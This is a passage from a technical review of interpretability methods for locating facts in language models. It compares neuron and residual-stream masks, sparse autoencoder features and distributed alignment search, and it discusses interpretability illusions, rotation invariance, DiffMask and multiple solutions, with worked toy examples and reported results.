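If single hidden units mix several attributes, a mask might work better on a different set of units. One candidate is the set of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to represent one concept. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, using RAVEL's questions about the country and continent of a city. They compared four publicly available autoencoders, with the network's own hidden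 units as the baseline.

Country and continent are a demanding pair to test, because a set of features passes only if it can be used to change the model's answer about a city's country to one on another continent without changing its answer about the city's continent.

On the larger models in *MIB*, masks over autoencoder features did not generally score higher than masks over plain hidden units. For continent, country and language, the autoencoder features scored 72%, 56% and 59% on Gemma-2, against 71%, 65% and 58% for hidden units. On Llama 3.1 8B they scored 72%, 57% and 57%, against 80%, 59% and 64%. Individual hidden units therefore aren't an especially bad choice, although DAS usually scores higher. Autoencoders also reconstruct the hidden vector imperfectly, and the error can change the model's answers before anyone intervenes on a feature.

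### Harm to other memorized text

RAVEL and *MIB* mask the residual stream at one token and check the effect on other attributes of the same subject. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, instead mask MLP neurons in every layer and check the effect on other memorized passages. A passage counts as memorized if the model, given its beginning, reproduces the rest almost word for word.

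The researchers compared five ways of finding the neurons responsible for a passage, including hard concrete gates and a brute-force search for the neurons with the largest effect. Each method had to select a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer. The researchers then switched off those neurons and measured how much of the passage the model still got right and whether it could still recite the other passages.

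Hard concrete gates were especially effective at removing the target passage. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons the gates selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target's tokens on average. But no method cleanly erased one passage while preserving the rest. Chang and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons also help the model recall some of the other passages.

The task may explain part of this. A localization method in this study receives the model, one passage and the number of neurons to name, but no list of other passages to protect. Elhelo and colleagues penalized harm to other facts and reported much less of it.

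A second experiment tests whether the methods can find neurons whose location is already known. For each of 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, Chang and colleagues picked a random subset of MLP neurons across all layers. They trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence, then counted how many of the neurons each method recovered. All five methods could find them to some extent and ranked in the same order as in the deletion test, with hard concrete gates again among the strongest.

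This agreement is some of the best evidence that learned masks find real locations, although training only a random subset of neurons is an artificial way to store a sentence. The experiment also shows why a mask can locate a fact without isolating it. The chosen neurons already served other functions before the new sentence was stored, so switching them off could harm other knowledge even if the mask identified every one correctly. Damage to a related fact therefore shows that the mask isn't specific to the target fact, but it doesn't prove that the mask is in the wrong place.

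A mask can also work by disrupting a mechanism that many facts share. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited facts in three models with ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, and with MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once. For each pairing of model and method, they trained a single mask over the edited weights to make the original answers more probable than the edited ones. The masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in a layer and reversed 82% to 90% of the edits used in training and 68% to 82% of edits to other facts. When the researchers kept such a mask active while editing with ROME, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They attribute the effect to a shared mechanism, in which an edit makes later attention layers focus too heavily on the new signal. Someone who trained such a mask on one edited fact without testing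 it on others could easily mistake that mechanism for the place where the fact is stored.

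## Why a fact may not line up with individual units

On questions about cities, the RAVEL masks disturbed 36% of the other answers, while a learned subspace that changed the target about as often disturbed 10%. A mask can fail where a subspace succeeds even with only two hidden units.

Suppose a network stores attribute $a$ along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and attribute $b$ along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Each attribute is either 1 or −1, and the state of the two units is

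$$h = a\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} + b\,\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2}$$

On the base prompt, $a = b = 1$, so the state is $(\sqrt2, 0)$. On the source prompt, which supplies the new values, $a = b = -1$, so the state is $(-\sqrt2, 0)$. The aim is to change $a$ without changing $b$.

| Intervention | New state | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(\sqrt2, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Swap unit 1 | $(-\sqrt2, 0)$ | −1 | −1 |
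| Swap unit 2 | $(\sqrt2, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Swap both units | $(-\sqrt2, 0)$ | −1 | −1 |
| Swap along $a$'s direction | $(0, -\sqrt2)$ | −1 | 1 |

The first four rows cover every possible mask, and none of them works, so a better loss or optimizer wouldn't help. The last row shows the result of moving the state along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ until its value in that direction matches the source. This changes unit 2 to $-\sqrt2$, which copying whole units could not do because unit 2 is 0 on both prompts.

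### How much leaks at other angles

An angle of 45 degrees is the worst case. Let $a$'s direction be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with $b$'s at right angles to it, and let the source differ from the base only in $a$, by $\Delta$. The two states then differ by $\Delta(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so swapping unit 1 changes that unit by $\Delta\cos\theta$. This change has a component of $\Delta\cos^2\theta$ along $a$'s direction and, ignoring the sign, $\Delta\sin\theta\cos\theta$ along $b$'s.

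| Angle | Share of the change in $a$ carried over | Leak into $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 10 degrees the mask works nearly as well as a perfect one, because a leak of 0.17 will often be too small to change an answer.

The same reasoning works for larger vectors. If $u$ is the direction of $a$, with length 1, then swapping a set of units transfers a share of the change in $a$ equal to the sum of $u_i^2$ over those units. Suppose $u$ is a random direction in Llama2-7B's residual stream, which has 4,096 coordinates, and the mask picks the units with the largest $u_i^2$. Suppose also that the source now differs from the base in a second attribute, which has its own random direction.

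| Units swapped | Change in $a$ carried over | Change in the second attribute carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 8% | 1% |
| 410 | 44% | 10% |
| 2,048 | 93% | 50% |

These figures are approximate, but they show that a mask can partly separate two attributes even when neither is related to the axes. Middling Cause and Iso scores, which most residual-stream masks get, are therefore weak evidence that an attribute lines up with individual units. A small mask with high Cause and Iso scores would be much better evidence.

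### More features than units

A network may also need to represent more features than it has units. It can do this through superposition, giving features directions that aren't at right angles. Take three features in two units, with directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. When only the first feature is on, reading the state along each of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes both errors, so two units can store three features as long as only one is on at a time. If the first two are on together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

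Unit 1 takes part in all three features here, so no mask can isolate the second or third. Rotating the axes doesn't fix this, because three directions can't all lie along two axes.

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 units and reconstruct them. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature from each group was on at any time. After training, features in the same group overlapped, while features from different groups were at right angles. Each group took up five dimensions. Huang and Hahn argue that features can share space with little interference when they exclude one another, and that this may matter more than how rarely each feature occurs.

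A question about a capital usually concerns one country, so "France" and "Japan" are good candidates for sharing units. If language models follow the same pattern as the toy network, the facts most important to separate with a mask may be the ones most likely to share units, which would make a single fact harder to isolate. However, real prompts can mention several countries, and a toy network is limited evidence about how a language model stores facts.

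### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream poses a more basic problem because its coordinates are partly arbitrary. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate a transformer's entire residual stream and adjust the model's weights so that every output stays the same.

The proof applies to networks that use RMSNorm, the root-mean-square division in Llama models. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so it makes no difference whether the network normalizes first or rotates first. Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation that may include a mirror reflection, and write vectors as rows. The new weights are

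$$\tilde W_{\text{embed}} = W_{\text{embed}}\,Q,\quad \tilde W_{\text{in}} = Q^\top W_{\text{in}},\quad \tilde W_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}}\,Q,\quad \tilde W_{\text{head}} = Q^\top W_{\text{head}}$$

The rotated embedding matrix turns the tokens of every prompt into rotated vectors $xQ$. When a block reads from the residual stream, the rotation cancels: $xQ\,Q^\top W_{\text{in}} = xW_{\text{in}}$. The block therefore does the same computation as before. Its output matrix then rotates the result to match the rotated stream. The final matrix undoes the rotation before the network computes its predictions.

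RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would interfere with the rotation, but one can first move those scales into the next weight matrix. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so the invariance fails for LayerNorm as it stands. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the network in an equivalent form that uses RMSNorm.

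Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the residual stream so that they can delete its least important directions and make the model smaller. The theorem also implies that a residual-stream mask can get a perfect score on one network and a useless score on another that behaves identically. If the two units at the start of this section were a residual stream, we could choose $Q$ so that $a$ lies along unit 1 and $b$ along unit 2. The network would answer every prompt as before, but the mask that selects unit 1 would now be perfect.

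### Where the axes are real

The theorem applies to finished weights, but training doesn't treat all directions alike. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. RMSNorm also has a separate scale for each coordinate during training. Either could give some coordinates a special role, and there are signs that this happens. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same kind of rotation to remove outliers so that language models can run on 4-bit numbers. This wouldn't help if the original coordinates were no different from randomly rotated ones. But a coordinate with unusually large values doesn't necessarily store a fact.

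Training can also be designed to make the axes matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains models with most of their weights forced to zero, and the parts responsible for simple tasks often contain neurons and residual-stream coordinates that match natural concepts. A rotated copy of such a model would give the same answers, but most of its weights would no longer be zero, so the constraint ties the model to particular axes. Making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable.

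The individual axes of MLP neurons are meaningful in any ordinary transformer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, and the function sets negative numbers to zero. The result is $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ to $(\sqrt2, 0)$, apply the function and rotate back, we get $(1, -1)$ instead. No change to the next weight matrix can correct this for all inputs. Rotating the residual stream, however, leaves the value of every MLP neuron unchanged. The rotation argument is therefore a reason to distrust masks over residual-stream dimensions but not masks over MLP neurons, although superposition can affect both.

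### Learning the direction instead

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the requirement that the answer be a set of units. To find where a model stores the continent of a city, it works as follows:

1. Choose a vector to search, such as the residual stream at the last token of the city's name, and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Start with $k$ random directions of length 1, all at right angles, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $V$.
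3. Run the model on a base prompt about Paris and a source prompt about Tokyo, and record the two vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$.
4. Run the base prompt again with the vector replaced by

$$h' = h_b + V^\top(Vh_s - Vh_b)$$

5. Compare the model's answer with the one the intervention should produce, which is "Asia".
6. Use the gradient of the error to turn the directions in $V$, keeping them at right angles and the model frozen, and repeat with other pairs of cities.
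7. Test the result on cities that played no part in training.

The expression $Vh_s - Vh_b$ is the difference between the two prompts along the chosen directions, and $V^\top$ converts it into a change to the hidden units. In the two-unit example, $V$ is the single row $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The base has a value of 1 along this direction and the source has a value of −1, so the intervention adds $-2\,(1,1)/\sqrt2 = (-\sqrt2, -\sqrt2)$ to the base and gives $(0, -\sqrt2)$, as in the table.

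A mask is the special case in which each row of $V$ points along one hidden unit. DAS can therefore match any mask of the same size in principle, and it usually does better. But a learned direction normally gives some weight to all 4,096 units, so DAS doesn't identify a specific set of neurons to remove.

### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

A method that is free to choose any direction can find a misleading one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping the activity along a direction can change the model's answer in the intended way through a part of the network that normally has no role in producing it.

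Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Only unit 3 carries $x$ to the output. Unit 1 also equals $x$, but it is disconnected, meaning that the output doesn't depend on it. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is always 0. Let $x$ be 1 on the base prompt and −1 on the source prompt.

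| Intervention | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Swap unit 3 | $(1, 0, -1)$ | −1 |
| Swap units 1 and 2 | $(-1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Swap along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | $(0, -1, 1)$ | −1 |

The last swap gives the right output without changing unit 3. Its direction combines the disconnected unit, which differs between the prompts, with the dormant one, which can affect the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that units 1 and 2 jointly carry $x$.

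MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 14,336 neurons of a layer write to 4,096 residual-stream coordinates, so at least 10,240 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect downstream. Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2-small with the sentences about Mary and John. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem, and they give a residual-stream example that held up under further tests.

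They also found that changing a fact by swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit Meng and colleagues made with ROME. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider what Makelov et al. call illusions to be discoveries about how networks represent information, and think a good method should be able to find them.

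Wu and colleagues' main argument concerns how to recognize an illusory direction. Their version of the test removes the part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, then repeats the swap with what is left. If the effect shrinks a lot, the direction counts as illusory. They apply this test to unit 3 of the toy network, the unit the network actually uses. The part of $(0,0,1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along that vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test wrongly classifies unit 3's direction as illusory.

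However, the calculation depends on the vector's length. The vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has length 0.45, but a swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1. If we rescale it, the swap has the full effect and unit 3 passes. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, but they state that this would make the apparent illusion larger, when it would make it smaller. With rescaling, the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also passes, so a toy network with a single output can't show whether the test is any good. Wu and colleagues are still right that activity in a real network varies in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may well include some of them.

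The reply is more convincing about the size of the effect in GPT-2-small. Makelov and colleagues mostly measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. In one MLP layer the reduction was 46.7%, but the swap made the model give the other name in only 4.2% of cases. In the residual stream, a DAS direction changed the answer 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues treat the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything. That seems right if the goal is to explain the model's answers, but a reduction of nearly half in a layer with almost no role still needs an explanation.

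Another objection is that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which lets the direction produce one memorized answer. This objection applies to any method that learns from so little data, including masks.

Their own experiments give further evidence that information can be spread across attention heads. They trained DAS separately on each head in the layer where the order of the names first appears, and every head scored 0%. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, while the attention block's whole output reached about 48%.

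### What this means for unit masks

The toy network suggests that masks are safer. Swapping units 1 and 2, alone or together, leaves the output at 1, because each unit takes its value from the source prompt, and the dormant unit is 0 there too. Only a mask that includes unit 3 changes the output. A mask that selects whole MLP neurons and copies their values from a real prompt can't use a disconnected neuron to activate a dormant one.

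There are at least three ways to lose this protection. The first is to let the optimizer learn the replacement value, as De Cao and colleagues did in their LSTM search. If the optimizer can set unit 2 to −1, the output becomes −1, and the mask selects a neuron that the network never uses for this task.

Cancellation is another reason a fact may not line up with individual units. Makelov and colleagues also describe their illusion as two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, and two neurons can do the same. Suppose an MLP layer has neurons $n_1$ and $n_2$ that both equal $x$, and the output is $x + n_1 - n_2$, where the first $x$ comes from elsewhere. If $x$ is 1, swapping in the value of $n_1$ from an input where $x$ is −1 changes the output from 1 to −1, but swapping the whole layer changes nothing. A mask that selects $n_1$ would look successful. Anyone who trains a mask within one layer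 should therefore also swap the entire layer. If a few neurons have a large effect and the whole layer has none, the mask may be disrupting a cancellation instead of locating a fact.

A mask over the residual stream can still mix a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The coordinates there are arbitrary up to rotation, so even a single coordinate may combine the two.

### The case for single neurons

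Individual neurons can still be meaningful. Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Transluce, a research organization, also compared the MLP neurons in their study of verb number with features from sparse autoencoders. When they ranked units with a common method, they needed somewhat more neurons than features to do the same job, but a better ranking method removed the difference.

In their study of state capitals, the ranking picked out 257 neurons for a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers selected 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They then scaled each group's activity up or down, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. Changing a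 single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions they tried. Because they chose the 23 neurons by hand, the groups look tidier than the full set of 257 would.

The entity neurons in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* come from a ranking. For each of 200 popular entities, the researchers wrote prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured every MLP neuron at the name's last token. They ranked neurons by

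$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

after putting all activations on a common scale. A neuron ranks high if it is strongly active on every prompt about the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

To test whether a single neuron was sufficient, the researchers replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", set the hidden vector there to an average over entities, and then activated that entity's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. The right answer was among the model's top five tokens in 63.3% of cases with the correct neuron, and in 1.8% with another entity's neuron. Using five neurons instead of one worked for only one more entity. The researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, sometimes far above normal levels, so 63.3% is probably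 optimistic.

Misspellings, acronyms and translations of a name usually led to the same neuron, which suggests that these neurons respond to the entity and not just to a word. But the published list of neurons gives some reason for caution. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the researchers measured activity at that word.

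The result also depends on the model. The table shows how many entities had a neuron that passed the removal test, and how many of those entities also passed an activation test with five neurons.

| Model | Passed removal | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

There is good evidence that some neurons in one family of models represent an entity. There is also good evidence for neurons that represent a step, such as naming a capital. Neither kind isolates a fact, because each corresponds to only part of one, and a mask for a single fact needs units that respond to the combination of subject and relation.

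### Masks in a different basis

If the original units are a poor choice, we can change the units and keep the mask. With a sparse autoencoder, let $f_b$ and $f_s$ be the feature values on the base and source prompts, and let the columns of $D$ be the directions that the features add to the hidden vector. One way to apply a mask $m$, where 1 means "swap this feature", is

$$h' = h_b + D\,\big(m \odot (f_s - f_b)\big)$$

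This leaves unchanged any part of $h_b$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It differs from a mask in rotated coordinates because an autoencoder can have more features than the vector has units. Arora, Wu and colleagues used autoencoders with eight features per unit, or 32,768 features for a vector of 4,096 units. Each of the three crowded directions in the superposition example could therefore have its own mask entry, which is impossible with a rotation. The directions would still overlap, so swapping one feature would still disturb the reading of the others.

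The features are trained for reconstruction, not to make an intervention succeed, so exploiting dormant pathways should be harder with a mask than with DAS. But for the same reason, the features may not match the attribute of interest. Arora, Wu and colleagues list known faults, such as one concept splitting into several features. These faults may help explain why feature masks mostly did no better than unit masks in *MIB*.

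Huang and Hahn's method rotates the hidden vector, as DAS does, but needs no questions and answers. It divides the rotated coordinates into groups. Using only the coordinates in one group at a time, it measures the distance from each recorded vector to its nearest neighbour, and it adjusts the rotation to make these distances small. The idea is that if a group holds features that exclude one another, the recorded vectors will cluster along a few lines and have close neighbours. If a group mixes unrelated features, the vectors will show every combination of them and so be further apart. When two groups still share a lot of information, the method merges them.

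Huang and Hahn tested the groups on five pieces of information that earlier work had located in GPT-2-small, such as the previous token or the order of two names. They swapped one group at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a few groups. The coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same effect and approaches 1 when a single group accounts for the whole effect. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

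| Coordinates | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components, two versions | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Clusters of autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Learned groups | 0.71 |

The first two rows tie, as the rotation argument predicts, so the original coordinates were no better than random ones in these tests. But the tests used groups of original coordinates that were fixed in advance. A trained mask can select any coordinates, so it might have done better.

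A mask over learned groups has far fewer entries to train, and its groups are more likely to correspond to something the model uses. Huang and Hahn report that in models with 2 billion parameters, separate groups handle knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from training. However, they compare each group to a variable that takes one value at a time. If one group holds the country, France and Japan are two values of the same variable, and a mask that selects the group will affect both. Separating them would require learning a direction inside the group from examples about France.

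## When the mask fits the prompts and not the fact

A mask that selects 22 of 4,096 residual-stream dimensions is one of roughly $2^{194}$ masks of that size:

$$\log_2\binom{4096}{22}\approx 194$$

The choice can therefore encode about 194 bits, while a single fact provides only a handful of training prompts. Elhelo and colleagues train on five paraphrases per question format. Suppose that on any one prompt only one mask in a billion stops the model from answering "Paris", and that the prompts are independent. About 25 trillion masks would still stop it on all five. Real paraphrases resemble one another, so each new one rules out fewer masks than this.

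Masks over MLP neurons can encode even more information. A rough upper estimate for the size of a mask in the 2026 study is 3,700 neurons. In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of which 3,700 to select can encode about 31,000 bits.

The loss also covers control facts and other formats, which rule out many more masks, and gradient descent doesn't select at random among the rest. So the count shows only that a mask could fit the training prompts rather than the fact. To find out whether it did, researchers need to test it on prompts not used in training.

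### What held-out tests can expose

A mask can depend on the wording of the training questions. If all five contain the word "capital", the mask might disrupt the link between that word and France, and the model could still answer a question about the seat of the French government. Held-out paraphrases test for this. The masks of Elhelo and colleagues still lowered accuracy on two paraphrases they were not trained on, so their effect was not limited to the five training questions. But the test is narrow, because all the prompts in a format share an instruction and a request to write the reply as "Answer: ...", and the same two held-out templates are used for every fact in a relation.

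Another shortcut is to suppress the first token of the answer, since the loss depends only on that token. If the model splits "San José" into several tokens, a mask for the capital of Costa Rica could work by suppressing "San". Testing other subjects reveals this if one of them has an answer that starts the same way, such as San Salvador. Official languages are a good test because many countries share Spanish or Arabic. No other country has Paris as its capital, so testing other capitals can't reveal the shortcut for France. The fill-in-the-blank question can, because its answer is also "Paris" and the mask must not change that answer.

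A mask might also change only how the model phrases its answer. The evaluation accepts a correct answer only within the first three tokens, so it would wrongly count the fact as gone if the model answered "The capital of France is Paris."

The optimizer can also protect only the control facts in the training set and damage others. Held-out facts test for this, and for capitals in the smallest model they cover about six countries. Accuracy on held-out facts changed little in the 2026 experiment, which is good evidence that the masks protect more than the control facts used in training.

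Testing a mask on question formats left out of its training would show whether its effect depends on the type of question. The main masks have no such formats, because each was trained to remove the fact in one format and preserve it in all the others. Elhelo and colleagues came close in a side experiment on OLMo-2-7B, where each mask had to preserve the fact in only one other format, but they measured the damage only on that protected format. The same masks could be tested on the formats left out of the loss. If the fact disappeared from those too, much of the reported separation would come from the training objective.

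### DiffMask and hindsight bias

In the DiffMask paper, De Cao and colleagues describe a related problem with masks over input tokens. Erasure looks for the smallest set of tokens that preserves the model's prediction. They argue that it suffers from hindsight bias, meaning that a search that starts from the prediction can drop tokens the model needed to reach it.

Their toy example is a small network that receives a list of digits and must decide whether it contains more 8s than 1s. When there are more 8s, erasure can drop everything except a single 8, because that 8 alone gives the same answer. Yet the network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must be counting both digits. In another example, a BERT model had to find in a passage where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Exact erasure kept little more than the answer and dropped the question, since the model picks that answer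 when there is nothing else to pick.

A better optimizer doesn't solve this, because it just finds the solution with hindsight bias more often. When De Cao and colleagues trained separate hard concrete gates for each sentence in a sentiment task, they reached an exact erasure solution for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE.

DiffMask instead trains a small predictor that chooses the mask from the model's own hidden states, and it uses the same predictor for every example. It works as follows:

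1. Run the frozen model on the input $x$ and record its output $y$ and its hidden states.
2. At each layer $k$ up to a chosen layer $\ell$, feed each token's embedding and hidden state to a classifier with one hidden layer. The classifier gives a gate $v_i^{(k)}$, where 0 means "drop this token".
3. Multiply the gates across layers, $z_i=\prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$, so that a zero at any layer is enough to drop the token.
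4. Replace the dropped tokens with a learned vector $b$, using $\hat x_i = z_i x_i + (1-z_i)\,b$.
5. Run the model on $\hat x$ and compare the new output $\hat y$ with $y$.

Training minimizes the expected number of tokens kept, $\mathcal L_0$, over the whole dataset, while limiting the change in the output:

$$\min_{\phi,b}\ \sum_{x}\mathcal L_0(\phi,b\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D[y\,\|\,\hat y]\le m$$

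Here $\phi$ stands for the predictor's weights, $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $m$ is the largest difference allowed. The gates start out almost fully open, which De Cao and colleagues consider essential for training to converge.

This design limits hindsight. The predictor can drop a token only if the hidden states up to that layer already indicate that the model doesn't need it. It also can't tailor a mask to one sentence, because the same weights must work for all 8,544 training sentences in the sentiment task.

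In the digit task, the embeddings alone don't show which two digits the network has to compare, and a predictor given only the embeddings keeps every digit. When it is also given the next layer, it keeps all the 8s and 1s equally and drops the rest. De Cao and colleagues built the network so that this layer handles one digit at a time and can't count, so the counting must happen later and the hidden states of all the 8s and 1s should matter equally. DiffMask's distance from this correct answer was 0.00, compared with 0.27 for exact erasure and between 0.18 and 0.27 for three other methods.

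The remedy is hard to apply to a single fact because it depends on sharing one predictor across many examples. With only five paraphrases about France, a predictor can overfit to the prompts as easily as a direct search can. De Cao and colleagues also trained on one sentence at a time in the sentiment task, this time masking hidden states. The learned replacement adapted to that sentence, so the method replaced every hidden state at every layer. Learning both a mask and its replacement values from prompts about Paris risks the same result.

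One could train a predictor on many facts and let it choose the units for a new one. This assumes that a rule for finding the units for Tokyo also works for Paris. That may be true of units that handle capitals in general, but the neurons that store one country's capital could be close to arbitrary. Training data is also scarce, since the 2026 study had only 23 to 32 usable capitals per model. Sharing only the replacement values across facts, by training them on many unrelated prompts, is easier.

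### Different masks for the same fact

Even when a mask passes every held-out test, other masks may do equally well. Suppose a network holds two copies of a fact, each of which needs all three of its neurons. To remove the fact, a mask must select one neuron from each copy, which gives nine possible masks. To restore it, a mask must select one whole copy, which gives two. To do both, a mask must select one whole copy and one neuron from the other, which gives six. A sparsity penalty is the same for masks of the same size, so the result depends on the random starting point. Such duplication may be one reason the neuron masks of Bayazit and colleagues differed so much between runs.

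Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for duplicates in multilingual and single-language versions of BERT and GPT. They call a set of neurons degenerate if switching off any part of it barely affects the probability of the right answer but switching off the whole set lowers it a lot. They find candidate neurons with integrated gradients rather than a learned mask, adding up each neuron's gradients as its value moves from a baseline to its normal level. They then test the candidates singly and in pairs. Ten candidates form 45 pairs but 1,023 non-empty subsets. They argue that a degenerate neuron isn't simply a spare, because it may also help store other facts.

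Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the search to groups of any size. They cluster strongly connected neurons and keep the clusters that can produce the right answer alone. In GPT-2, switching off some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.32% on average, and switching off all of them lowered it by 55.60%. The first drop is small partly because the selection step favours groups that work alone. The 2023 evidence looks weak in this comparison, because switching off both neurons in a pair found by the earlier method lowered the probability by only 0.9%.

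The pattern doesn't require two copies of a fact either. Suppose the score for "Paris" is 5 points above that of its only rival, and two neurons each contribute 3 points to that lead. The probability of "Paris" is 0.99 with both neurons on, 0.88 with one off and 0.27 with both off. This is much like the GPT-2 result, but here each neuron just adds a fixed amount to the score.

Researchers can count every solution in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible sub-network of neurons and connections on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that worked.

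These counts overstate the problem for masks over hidden units. A sub-network needs at least one neuron in each hidden layer, which allows only 7 × 7 = 49 sets of hidden neurons in the XOR network. Many of the 85 solutions must therefore use the same neurons with different connections. The test also requires only sufficiency, and tests of necessity or specificity would presumably reject some of the solutions, but sparsity did not single out one.

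It isn't clear how this extends to language models. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations (a sub-network plus a logical role for each of its neurons) rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions reduced that number, at least up to four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks, but they also have far more to store.

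Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being unique. But to locate a fact, it makes sense to train masks from several starting points, then exclude the selected units and search again. If the second search also succeeds, the first didn't find the only location. Elhelo and colleagues suggest this kind of repeated search as future work.

### Does each question format have its own storage?

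Elhelo and colleagues conclude from their masks that models store a fact at least partly by question format. They argue that if the formats shared a store, damaging it would remove the fact in every format, while damaging the components that read from it in one format would affect every fact in that format. Their masks neither removed the fact in every format nor affected every fact in one format.

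This argument assumes that a mask disables the whole store. Suppose four units hold the capital of France, each with a value of 1, and the model uses all four for both open and multiple-choice questions. It adds up their values with weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 for open questions and 1, 1, 2 and 2 for multiple choice, and it needs a total of at least 3 to answer correctly.

| Units set to zero | Total for open question | Total for multiple choice |
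|---|---|---|
| None | 6, correct | 6, correct |
| 1 and 2 | 2, wrong | 4, correct |
| 3 and 4 | 4, correct | 2, wrong |

Restoring only units 1 and 2 on a corrupted prompt would bring back the open answer but not the multiple-choice one. Units 1 and 2 are therefore necessary, sufficient and specific for the open question, as units 3 and 4 are for multiple choice, even though both formats use the same store. The loss favors this split because it penalizes masks that damage answers in other formats.

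Masks for two formats overlapped by only 5%, even when they could share units, but Elhelo and colleagues don't compare this with the overlap between two masks for the same fact in the same format. If that overlap is also low, we can learn little about formats from the 5%. They partly concede this in their limitations, saying that their experiments don't establish how many sets of components encode a fact, either within a format or across formats.

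### Evidence from training

Elhelo and colleagues' other evidence comes from following 230 facts in six formats through 105 checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-3-7B, without using masks. They count a fact as learned in a format at the first checkpoint where the average probability of the right answer exceeds 0.6, on a scale where chance is 0. They count a format as learned once the model passes this test on at least 25% of the facts.

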